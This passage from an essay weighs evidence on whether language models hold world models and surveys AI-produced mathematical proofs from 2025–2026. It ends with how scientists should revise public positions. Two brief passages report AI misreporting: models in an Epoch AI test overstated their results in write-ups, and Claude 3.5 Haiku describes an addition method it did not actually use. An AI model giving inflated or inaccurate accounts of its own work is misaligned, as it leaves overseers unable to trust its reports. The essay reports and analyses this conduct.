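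The planned rhyme is relevant to the paper's description of "haphazardly stitching together" sequences, because the language model had partly determined the end of the line before it generated the middle. But a planned rhyme isn't a model of anything outside the text.

Three studies tested how common such planning is. In January, *What's the plan?* (2026) reported signs of planning in all 23 models it examined. When researchers made a model more likely to answer with a particular noun, the article it chose before the noun changed to fit. In May, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that probes at the line break of a couplet could predict the coming rhyme, and did so better in larger Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. But in April, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) concluded that its models began the second line with little planning. Features that mark the approaching end of a line became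 active about halfway through, and the model looked back for the rhyme only after that. Some of the disagreement may come from the methods, because a probe can predict a rhyme even if the network has stored only the sound it has to match and has not yet chosen a word.

The tracing method has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. They present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, but don't estimate how often a model relies on them.

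### Good directions from an incoherent map

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from networks that perform very well but have a poor model of their subject. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of Manhattan taxi rides. Each training text named a starting intersection and a destination, then listed the direction to take at each step. The city had 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets. One network trained on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under randomly varied traffic, and a third on random walks.

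All three networks gave legal routes for 96% to 99% of new pairs of intersections, and the first found the shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe could read the current intersection from the networks' internal activity with at least 91% accuracy. These results might suggest that the networks contained a map.

Vafa and colleagues argue that such tests are too easy. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the game still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Mistakes about the state of the board would show up only many moves later.

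They therefore used two tests that cover longer continuations. In the first, two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. In the second, the intersection or the destination differs, and if a continuation is legal after only one of the routes, the network should allow it only after that route.

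| Routes in the training data | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same situation treated alike | Different situations told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest in varied traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Some of these low scores may be unfair. If a network's training data contained only shortest routes, it is correct about that data when it gives almost no probability to legal turns off the shortest route, but the test counts this as an error about the streets. That doesn't explain the result for the third network, which was trained on random routes and still treated the same situation alike only half the time. The test is strict, though, because a single continuation allowed after one route but not the other counts as a failure.

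Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the third network's directions. To fit all the directions, they had to add streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that crossed other streets. Random errors don't explain this, because when they added errors at the same rate to correct directions, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

The flaws mattered once the networks faced detours. In one test, a program sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn that the network had ranked last. The network trained on shortest routes reached its destination legally 99% of the time with no detours, 66% with detours at 1% of turns, and 6% with detours at 10% of turns. The network trained on random routes still succeeded 93% of the time when the program replaced half its turns.

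Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games passed both and kept playing legally after forced detours. The version trained on championship games failed both, and its play broke down as soon as detours were forced. So the clearest example of a world model in a network depended on training with random games, which no good player would play. Human writing is probably more like the championship games, because people leave out most of what could happen.

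They found a similar gap in the large language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about who sits in which of three seats. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it was consistent only 21% of the time about which further clues were allowed.

### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts the motion of planets has learned why they move as they do. The historical comparison is between Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton, who explained the ellipses by a force:

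F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that don't involve orbits.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, giving it only a few correct answers. A network that had already learned Newton's mechanics should need very few, but this one predicted the forces badly.

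Vafa and colleagues next gave the network more examples and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. For one sample of solar systems the formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which makes no physical sense, and each of the other four samples produced a different formula. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when they replaced the network with a simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities. They also ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave the models a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and asked for the remaining values. The models mostly did poorly, although the researchers had not told them in the prompt that the values were forces.

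The study shows that a network can predict very well without learning the deeper model, but not that the network had no model at all. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of the planets on one another, so each simulated orbit was an ellipse. A network could have predicted these orbits using something like Kepler's laws, which don't involve force.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility. They first noticed that the 2025 network represented space poorly. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so neighbouring positions were unrelated at the start of training. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

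What the new networks learned depended on how much of the past they could use. With a window of 100 positions, linear probes could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With a window of only two positions, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The last two positions are enough to calculate the next one using Newton's law, while fitting an ellipse takes a longer record.

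So a transformer can represent an orbit in either Kepler's terms or Newton's. With a long window it learned Kepler's account, which also gave better predictions. Liu and colleagues used probes without interventions, so they have not shown that the networks calculate with the quantities the probes detected. They also had to know what to look for, and they chose the two-position window because they already knew Newton's law.

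### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Arithmetic is a useful test because everyone agrees on what the correct model would be. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how language models do arithmetic and, as Vafa and colleagues report, found "bags of heuristics" rather than a single coherent method. Each heuristic is a narrow rule of thumb, such as favouring answers in a certain range when the inputs are of a certain size. Another group reached a similar conclusion about Othello-GPT that year, which fits Nanda's evidence that the model has more than one way of finding legal moves.

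Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) provides similar evidence. It reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit. For example, if the first path narrowed the sum to between 88 and 97 and the second found that it ends in 5, the answer could only be 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the one, the standard school method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it.

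These rules fall between a memorized list of sums and an understanding of addition that works for numbers of any length. A few of them combined can cover many sums that the model has never encountered. But a set of rules fitted to common cases should do well on those and get worse beyond them, much as GPT-3 did when the numbers grew longer. Rules of thumb and world models can also overlap. Haiku's last-digit path follows a real regularity of arithmetic, and Othello-GPT combines a nearly complete representation of the board with what may be shortcuts.

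### How much of the 2021 sentence survives?

Reviewers in 2026 still interpret this evidence differently. *From Tokens to States* concludes that language models develop representations "far richer than their token-level objective requires". That goes too far. Tracking the board is the most dependable way to predict legal moves in Othello, so the objective itself rewards it, and the studies of Manhattan and of orbits suggest that networks tend to learn no more than they need to predict well enough. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that transformers can internalize game boards and coordinates, but describes them as "often reactive rather than truly predictive" and easily disrupted by changes.

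The world models that researchers have found are partial, and the task of prediction shapes them. For random Othello games, the world model is nearly complete. For Manhattan, it works for ordinary trips but fails at detours. For planets, it can describe the path accurately without capturing the cause. Nobody has measured how complete the world models of today's largest systems are, because current methods explain only fragments of what those systems do.

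This refutes the strongest reading of the 2021 sentence, that a system trained to predict strings has no internal model of what the strings are about. Bender and colleagues' argument applied to any such system, and Othello-GPT meets their definition of a language model, so one clear counterexample is enough. A more moderate reading, that fluent text does not guarantee a coherent model behind it, has held up well. Vafa's networks are better evidence for it than anything the paper could cite in 2021.

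Bender and Koller's use of the phrase suggests a reading on which nothing ties the model's words to things outside language. The experiments don't test that reading. A critic can grant that Othello-GPT contains a board and still deny that its token "C5" refers to a square, because whether it does depends on one's theory of meaning. Salvaggio's suggestion that a language model may have a model only of "its *own* world", made of patterns in how people write, is easier to test. It fits Othello-GPT fairly well, because the moves in a transcript determine everything about the board, but it fits Llama-2 less well, because the positions of cities are not patterns in how people write, even though the model learned them only from writing.

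## What have later models done, and does recombination explain it?

Mathematics offers the clearest test of the claim that a language model only recombines text. A model cannot copy a proof that nobody has written, and a person or a program can check whether the proof is right. One common explanation of how models produce new proofs is that they recombine published text and methods. Another is that they search through many attempts, guided by training that rewarded correct answers. A third is that they reason in the ordinary sense, drawing conclusions from premises and dropping a line of thought when it fails. The models that produced these proofs are all post-trained, so their results don't test Bender and Koller's argument about pure language models.

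### From contest problems to open problems

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Each model scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal, which about a tenth of the contestants won. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. Neither solved the sixth problem, a puzzle about covering a grid with rectangular tiles. The best public model that the testing project MathArena tried scored 13 points.

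The organisers choose new problems every year, so copying is an unlikely explanation. But a well-trained pupil can solve these problems with standard methods, and everyone knows that each has a fairly short solution, which isn't guaranteed for open problems.

The next test was a list of more than a thousand questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, from early 2026, reports that AI tools had helped move about 100 of them to the "solved" column since October 2025. Mostly the tools had found solutions that were already published, and OpenAI staff had to withdraw an announcement that presented such finds as new. The article described AI as "nowhere near" solving major open problems.

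That judgement was out of date within months. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two amateurs in their early twenties, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier solution. They had announced a solution to a different problem at Christmas, but then learned that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Price later gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that the model's proof took less than a page and did not use the probability theory that people had always started from.

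Failures far outnumbered successes. In May, a Google DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2*n*, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

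Erdős did better in 1946 by shrinking the grid until a longer distance became one unit. On a grid with whole-number coordinates, √65 is a common distance because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Each point far from the edge has 16 others at that distance, so dividing all the coordinates by √65 gives about 8*n* pairs one unit apart. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more pairs, but the gain is slow. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs would stay below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* was large enough.

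In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues published a simplified version of the model's disproof with their comments. The proof starts by treating the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + b*i*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Two points are one unit apart if their difference has length 1, as 3/5 + (4/5)*i* does. Mathematicians can build richer number systems by adding other roots, such as √5. The degree of a system is the number of basic elements needed to write all its members. The system built from fractions and *i* has degree 2, because its basic elements are 1 and *i*. Adding √5 raises the degree to 4 (1, *i*, √5 and *i*√5).

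The natural way to extend Erdős's construction is to fix one system and use more and more of its points. Will Sawin, one of the nine, shows that this leads back to Erdős's old bound whichever system one picks, so experts had no sign that richer systems would help. The model's proof instead fixes the size of the region and lets the degree grow. If the degree is 2*f*, the construction gives at most A^*f* points and, up to a factor of two, at least B^*f* pairs one unit apart, where A and B do not depend on *f*. The number of pairs is then at least about

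*n*^(log B / log A)

If B is larger than A, the exponent is above 1 and stays there as *n* grows, which Erdős had thought impossible. With A = 100 and B = 110, for example, the exponent would be about 1.02.

The hard part is keeping B above A. This requires number systems that contain many numbers of length 1 and whose points do not thin out too much as the degree rises. Known mathematics can meet both requirements. Golod and Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to build infinite towers of suitable systems, and three other mathematicians had published towers with stronger properties than the proof needs. The method for finding numbers of length 1 resembles one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. The new step was to let the degree grow without limit in a problem about points on a plane.

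In the simplified proof, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture. Sawin then raised the exponent to 1.014114 (Senger 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*). *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a check of the disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. The check took 14,831 lines and assumed two older published results.

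The nine disagree about how impressive the idea was. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample himself, using systems of bounded degree. He considered raising the degree but found it a "very scary dynamic" that often fails. Arul Shankar credits the model with original and ingenious ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found the counterexample about as quickly if someone had asked them to look. Nobody had a reason to ask, because nearly everyone thought Erdős was right.

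Timothy Gowers first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture and was relieved to learn it was a disproof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. He suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the length of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. "Look for a counterexample" is a short hint, though a surprising one. He guesses that the full set of hints for this problem would be fairly short, but he does not expect AI to stay limited to problems of that kind.

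### Schneier's view and the proofs of the autumn

In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author made a similar but more general claim in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, on Schneier on Security. They wrote that AI's results in mathematics were generally either counterexamples or known techniques applied to problems where experts had not thought of using them. They counted such discoveries as creative but said that no AI had yet built a substantial new theory to solve a problem, though this might soon change.

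The first big result of the autumn fits the description. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) report in *After Math* that on 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds from a smooth start. Such a flow would be a counterexample to the hope that smooth flows stay smooth. The mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related equations with AI, and Tao (2026) describes their proof as taking Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's existing approach further than people had managed.

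In November two results did not fit the first half of Schneier's pattern, because both were proofs of statements that mathematicians believed to be true. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns low-degree polynomials that take many yes-or-no inputs and always give a value between 0 and 1. It says, roughly, that if the value varies noticeably, at least one input must have a noticeable effect on it. It implies that a quantum computer cannot usually answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer readings of the data than an ordinary computer needs. A start-up's AI system found the proof, and experts have since read and understood it. In September 2025 Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, had written that GPT-5 could help a researcher get unstuck but almost certainly could not write a whole paper (quoted in Willison 2025).

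On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is that the number of primes up to *n* stays very close to the number expected if each whole number *x* were prime with probability 1/ln *x*. Aaronson (2026) used the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* as a joke at the expense of the phrase "stochastic parrots", though many people on social media took it for an insult to the models.

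Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines long. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes compiling all 175,187 files and running two separate proof-checking programs on them, without finding an error. A Lean check shows that the code proves the stated theorem, but it does not explain the proof, which nobody fully understands yet. Rubinstein's 265-page guide relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove, referring readers to the code instead.

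It is therefore too early to say whether the proof contains a new theory or breaks the second half of Schneier's pattern. Early signs suggest that it draws on a great deal of known mathematics. Tao writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof appears to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a vast set of links between number theory and other fields. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that Tao said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Schneier's description is broad enough to include a new connection.

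In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) compares the result to the brute force with which the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, partly because of the proof's length, which he gives as 250,000 pages. The length of this first version is poor evidence of brute force. Alpöge later admitted that the page figure was a joke and that he had made the proof long on purpose, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Five days after the announcement, a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

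Marcus has a stronger case about the human contribution. Alpöge worked on the problem with Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account, in which he steered the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. The unit distance disproof is better evidence of what a model can do by itself, because OpenAI's model produced the mathematics in one go.

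The Riemann hypothesis has a different advantage as evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about dangerous AI, as saying that people had named this problem in advance. Yudkowsky was replying to the suspicion that AI companies announce whichever famous problems turn out to be easy for AI.

### Kiwis and towers

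Other studies found models failing at much easier problems. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 questions from a standard test of primary-school arithmetic into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. They tested more than 20 models, and most did worse on the new versions, which suggests that those models had partly memorized the originals. But GPT-4o, one of the strongest, lost less than a percentage point.

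Scores fell far more when the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, had the largest drop, about 65 points. An early reasoning model, o1-preview, dropped 17.5 points.

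One would expect this from a system that matches phrases to operations, since a number after "but" in a school problem usually matters. The study did not report how people do on the same questions, and some pupils would surely subtract the kiwis too. But someone who could solve the harder problems that o1-preview solves would rarely make that mistake.

Apple researchers published a second study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues), in June 2025. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones at medium difficulty, but both kinds eventually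 failed completely, at around ten discs on the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less before answering, although they had room for more. Including the solution method in the prompt barely helped.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a partly joking paper that found a serious mistake. In another of the puzzles, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. The study had marked the models wrong for not solving versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Lawsen also argued that the longest Hanoi solutions would not fit within the models' output limit, and showed that models could write a short program that prints every move for 15 discs.

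The output limit cannot explain the failure at ten discs, because 1,023 moves fit easily. A small error rate might. The table shows how often a system would finish without a mistake if it got each move right with the stated probability:

| Discs | Moves | 99.9% of moves right | 99.99% of moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost never | 4% |

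So a model that collapses totally on long puzzles may still have the method but carry it out unreliably, which also matters. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles, and their results partly supported each side. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable versions. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at about eight discs, even when they could give their answers in stages.

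Later systems can largely handle long problems, though with outside help. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used a small language model to solve a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave it the strategy, asked for one move at a time and took a vote among several answers. By late 2026, AI systems were producing Lean proofs of tens of thousands of lines with no invalid step, but Lean rejects errors as they arise. Neither result shows that a model working alone would ignore irrelevant details such as the small kiwis.

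Epoch AI (2026), a research group, tested something closer to original research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. It asked models to invent a way of training AI that would match a recent human method, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The first two models, which had not seen the human method, fell far short of it, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task. The test covers a single invention, so it is weak evidence of how often models would fail at others.

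### Which account fits?

If recombination means joining passages of text, it does not explain the proof of the unit distance result. No earlier text contained such a proof, and the ideas it combines had rarely appeared together, so statistics about which words go together would have favored other ideas. The proof does recombine known methods, but so does a great deal of good mathematics by people, and both Gowers and Tsimerman would have accepted the paper for a leading journal. The methods also have to fit together, because the proof works only if B stays above A, and nobody could ensure that by "haphazardly stitching together" what others had written.

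Search guided by rewards explains more. It predicts that models will be strongest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. It also accounts for the 344 Erdős problems that DeepMind's agent failed to solve, and for the many false proofs that, as Wood points out, nobody announces. It explains Epoch AI's test less well, because the models could measure how well each training method worked and still found nothing good. It also doesn't explain where the promising attempts come from. Most of OpenAI's several hundred results in October came from a single prompt each, according to a Quanta report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). There are far too many possible proofs for a model to find the right one at random, so training must have taught it a good deal about which steps to try.

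Shankar read the model's written reasoning that led to the unit distance disproof. The model ran through a wide range of ideas quickly, most of them attempts at a counterexample, and then worked out the right one methodically. At one point it wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look." A mathematician who worked like this would be both reasoning and searching, so the two accounts don't exclude each other.

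There are two reasons for caution about calling it reasoning. A model's written steps may not match its internal calculation, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one but added by a different method. A model can also solve hard problems and still be misled by an irrelevant remark in an easy one, as the kiwi problems show. If reasoning means producing long arguments on unsolved problems, with each step supporting the next, then current models do it, but less reliably than their best results suggest.

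### The claim of human-level intelligence

Chen, Belkin and colleagues, four academics at the University of California San Diego, draw a much larger conclusion in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026. They argue that general intelligence means competence across many fields, with enough depth in each, and that current language models have it. In their view, it does not require perfection or mastery of every field, which no person has, or a mind that works like a human one. They take models' success on new mathematical problems as evidence against the view that models are just parrots.

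A week later, in the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) cited the comment as a recent case of an old argument that uses the experiences of disabled people to make language models seem human. The argument is that blind or deafblind people develop concepts without some of the senses, so a model's lack of senses need not rule out understanding. Bender replies that nobody has shown models to be like people, with inner lives and relationships, and that the comparison demeans disabled people by likening them to something that is plainly not human. Her objection is a good reason to drop the comparison, but it does not settle whether a system without senses can be intelligent, and Chen and colleagues base their case mainly on what the models can do.

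Marcus's post on the Riemann proof poses a more direct challenge, though he did not write it in reply to the comment. He points out that the proof depended on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had written for it, and that medicine and business have nothing similar. Williams likewise thinks models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Marcus also argues that human-level AI would not have needed Alpöge's guidance, which is less convincing because mathematicians need each other's help too.

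Chen and colleagues can accept that the models' abilities are uneven, because their definition doesn't require mastery of every field. Epoch AI's result counts against them only if human-level intelligence includes the ability to invent a new way of training AI, which most people couldn't do either.

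## When should a scientist revise a public position?

Anyone who accuses critics of language models of refusing to change their minds needs a standard for when they should. Probability theory provides a standard for how much a piece of evidence should change a person's beliefs. It does not cover when a scientist may defend a theory against an awkward result, or what a scientist who has privately lost confidence in a theory owes to other people.

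### How far one result should move a belief

Suppose a critic is 80% confident that text-trained systems cannot solve new mathematical problems, and then a system appears to solve one. If the critic's claim is true, an apparent success has a low probability, say 0.05, since someone may have marked a wrong proof as correct. If the claim is false, an apparent success is much more likely, say 0.6, though a capable system can still fail at a hard problem.

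Now imagine 1,000 situations like this one. The claim is true in 800 of them, and a success occurs in 40 of those. The claim is false in the other 200, and a success occurs in 120 of those. That makes 160 successes, and the claim is true in only 40 of them. The critic's confidence should therefore fall to a quarter. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the same answer:

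(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25

A second, independent success would lower it to about 0.03.

The result changes if the answers may have leaked into the training data, because even a system that cannot solve new problems might then produce a correct proof. If this raises the probability of a correct proof from such a system from 0.05 to 0.4, and we keep the probability for a system that can solve new problems at 0.6 for simplicity, the critic's confidence falls only to 0.73.

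A correct proof from a language model should not lower confidence in a critic's claim at all if the claim is definitional. Suppose the critic holds that a system has solved a problem only if it means something by its proof, and that meaning requires a human intention. A correct proof is then equally likely whether or not one accepts this definition.

| Situation | Probability of a success if the claim is true | Probability of a success if it is false | Confidence after one success |
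|---|---|---|---|
| New problem, no sign of a leak | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Answers may have leaked | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| Definitional claim | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.80 |

Two honest people can therefore see the same proof and reach very different conclusions because they disagree about the probabilities in the middle columns. Those probabilities need evidence too. A critic who suspects that the proof leaked into the training data can search the data for it, as Brown and colleagues did for the three-digit sums they gave GPT-3.

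The theorem also applies to failures. With the figures in the table's first row, a failure would raise the critic's confidence only from 0.8 to about 0.90, because the critic expected the system to fail. If a failure raises confidence in a claim, a success must lower it, so someone who says that no success could count against a claim cannot also cite failures in its favour.

Real evidence is usually weaker than in this example, so most revisions should be small. Tetlock and three colleagues (2020) reported in *Small steps to accuracy* that people who revise their beliefs in small increments make better forecasts. Small revisions are easy to leave unannounced, so after several years a scientist's views may be very different from the ones they last stated in public.

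### When a theory may be protected

A failed prediction doesn't show which belief was wrong, because a theory yields predictions only together with other assumptions. The philosopher Karl Popper thought scientists should state in advance which observation would make them give up their theory. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos replied in *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), a BBC radio talk, that some followers of Newton could not have named such an observation. He held that scientists work within research programmes, which have a "hard core" of central claims and a "protective belt" of further assumptions. When a prediction fails, scientists normally keep the core and change something in the belt.

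Scientists are often right to keep a theory when some observations seem to contradict it. In the 19th century, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. They kept the laws, proposed an unseen planet and calculated its position, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, but nobody found a planet that explained it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* notes that astronomers lived with this problem for decades, until Einstein's theory solved it, and that Lakatos thought they were right not to abandon Newton sooner. Copernicus's followers had to wait even longer. If the earth moves round the sun, the nearest stars should shift slightly against the others over the year, but nobody detected this until 1838, almost three centuries after Copernicus published.

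Lakatos thought only some ways of rescuing a theory were legitimate. A research programme is progressive if its new versions predict things that nobody would otherwise expect and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its defenders only adjust it to fit known facts, or if its new predictions keep failing. His main example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, which had predicted that the working class would become poorer and that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrialized society. When neither happened, Marxists came up with explanations after the fact.

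By this standard, the critics' appeal to spurious cues was a good move in 2019. It protected the view that BERT did not understand the arguments in its test, but it also correctly predicted that BERT would do badly once the cues were removed. The suggestion that GPT-3 had memorized its sums was also testable, but its prediction mostly failed for three-digit addition.

Scientists can also protect a claim by narrowing it, a move Lakatos studied in mathematics. People once conjectured that for every solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. This holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has twice as many of each, which gives 4. Restricting the conjecture to solids without holes leaves a claim worth knowing, but restricting it to "solids for which the answer is 2" makes it true by definition.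 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this "empty tautology" as the danger in this kind of defence. Critics of language models empty their claim in the same way if they decide that a task needed no understanding only after a model has succeeded at it.

Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme, because it can recover. He thought it was "not dishonest to stick to a degenerating programme" and try to improve it, but that honesty required keeping its record public. A scientist may go on defending a theory whose predictions have failed, as long as other people can see that they failed.

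### How experts explain failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what experts do when they turn out to be wrong. He asked specialists to forecast political events, including the fate of the Soviet Union in 1988, and interviewed them again once the outcomes were clear. Experts who said they were 80% confident were right only about half the time.

In part of this research, Tetlock asked experts in advance for three numbers: how confident they were in their own understanding of the situation, how probable an outcome was if they were right, and how probable it was if a rival view was right. As in the mathematical example, he could then use Bayes's theorem to calculate how much each expert should change their confidence. Experts whose forecasts had failed typically changed it much less than their own estimates implied.

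Many experts whose predictions failed said the event had almost happened. Others said they were wrong only about the timing, or that something unforeseeable had intervened. Any of these explanations may be true in a given case, but they are suspicious as a group because experts used them selectively. Those who had been right rarely said they had almost been wrong.

In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that in the 1980s American conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change, while liberals feared that Ronald Reagan's policies were driving it back towards Stalinism. Neither group expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's. Yet afterwards nearly everyone felt that they had been right in some way, and conservatives said that American pressure had forced the Soviet Union to transform itself. Tetlock's experts were forecasting politics,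 not testing scientific theories, so his figures do not carry over to language researchers. But these researchers can still use his method of writing down probabilities before a test, which makes it harder to adjust them afterwards.

### The case for revising in public

A scientist can satisfy Bayes's theorem by changing their mind privately. The argument for also saying so in public is that other people rely on their earlier statements. Most readers cannot check a claim about neural networks themselves, and they will reasonably assume that an expert who never withdrew one still believes it. A journalist may quote the claim years later on the same assumption.

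Even a published correction may not reach people who heard the original claim. In 2013, Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann reported that Germans with noble-sounding surnames such as Kaiser ("emperor") were more likely to be managers than people called Koch ("cook"). Uri Simonsohn found that they had not properly allowed for how common each name was. With a better method and more data, the effect disappeared, and the three published the new result together in 2014. But in January 2018 a major German weekly still presented the original finding as true. The journalist printed a correction within a month of learning about the mistake.

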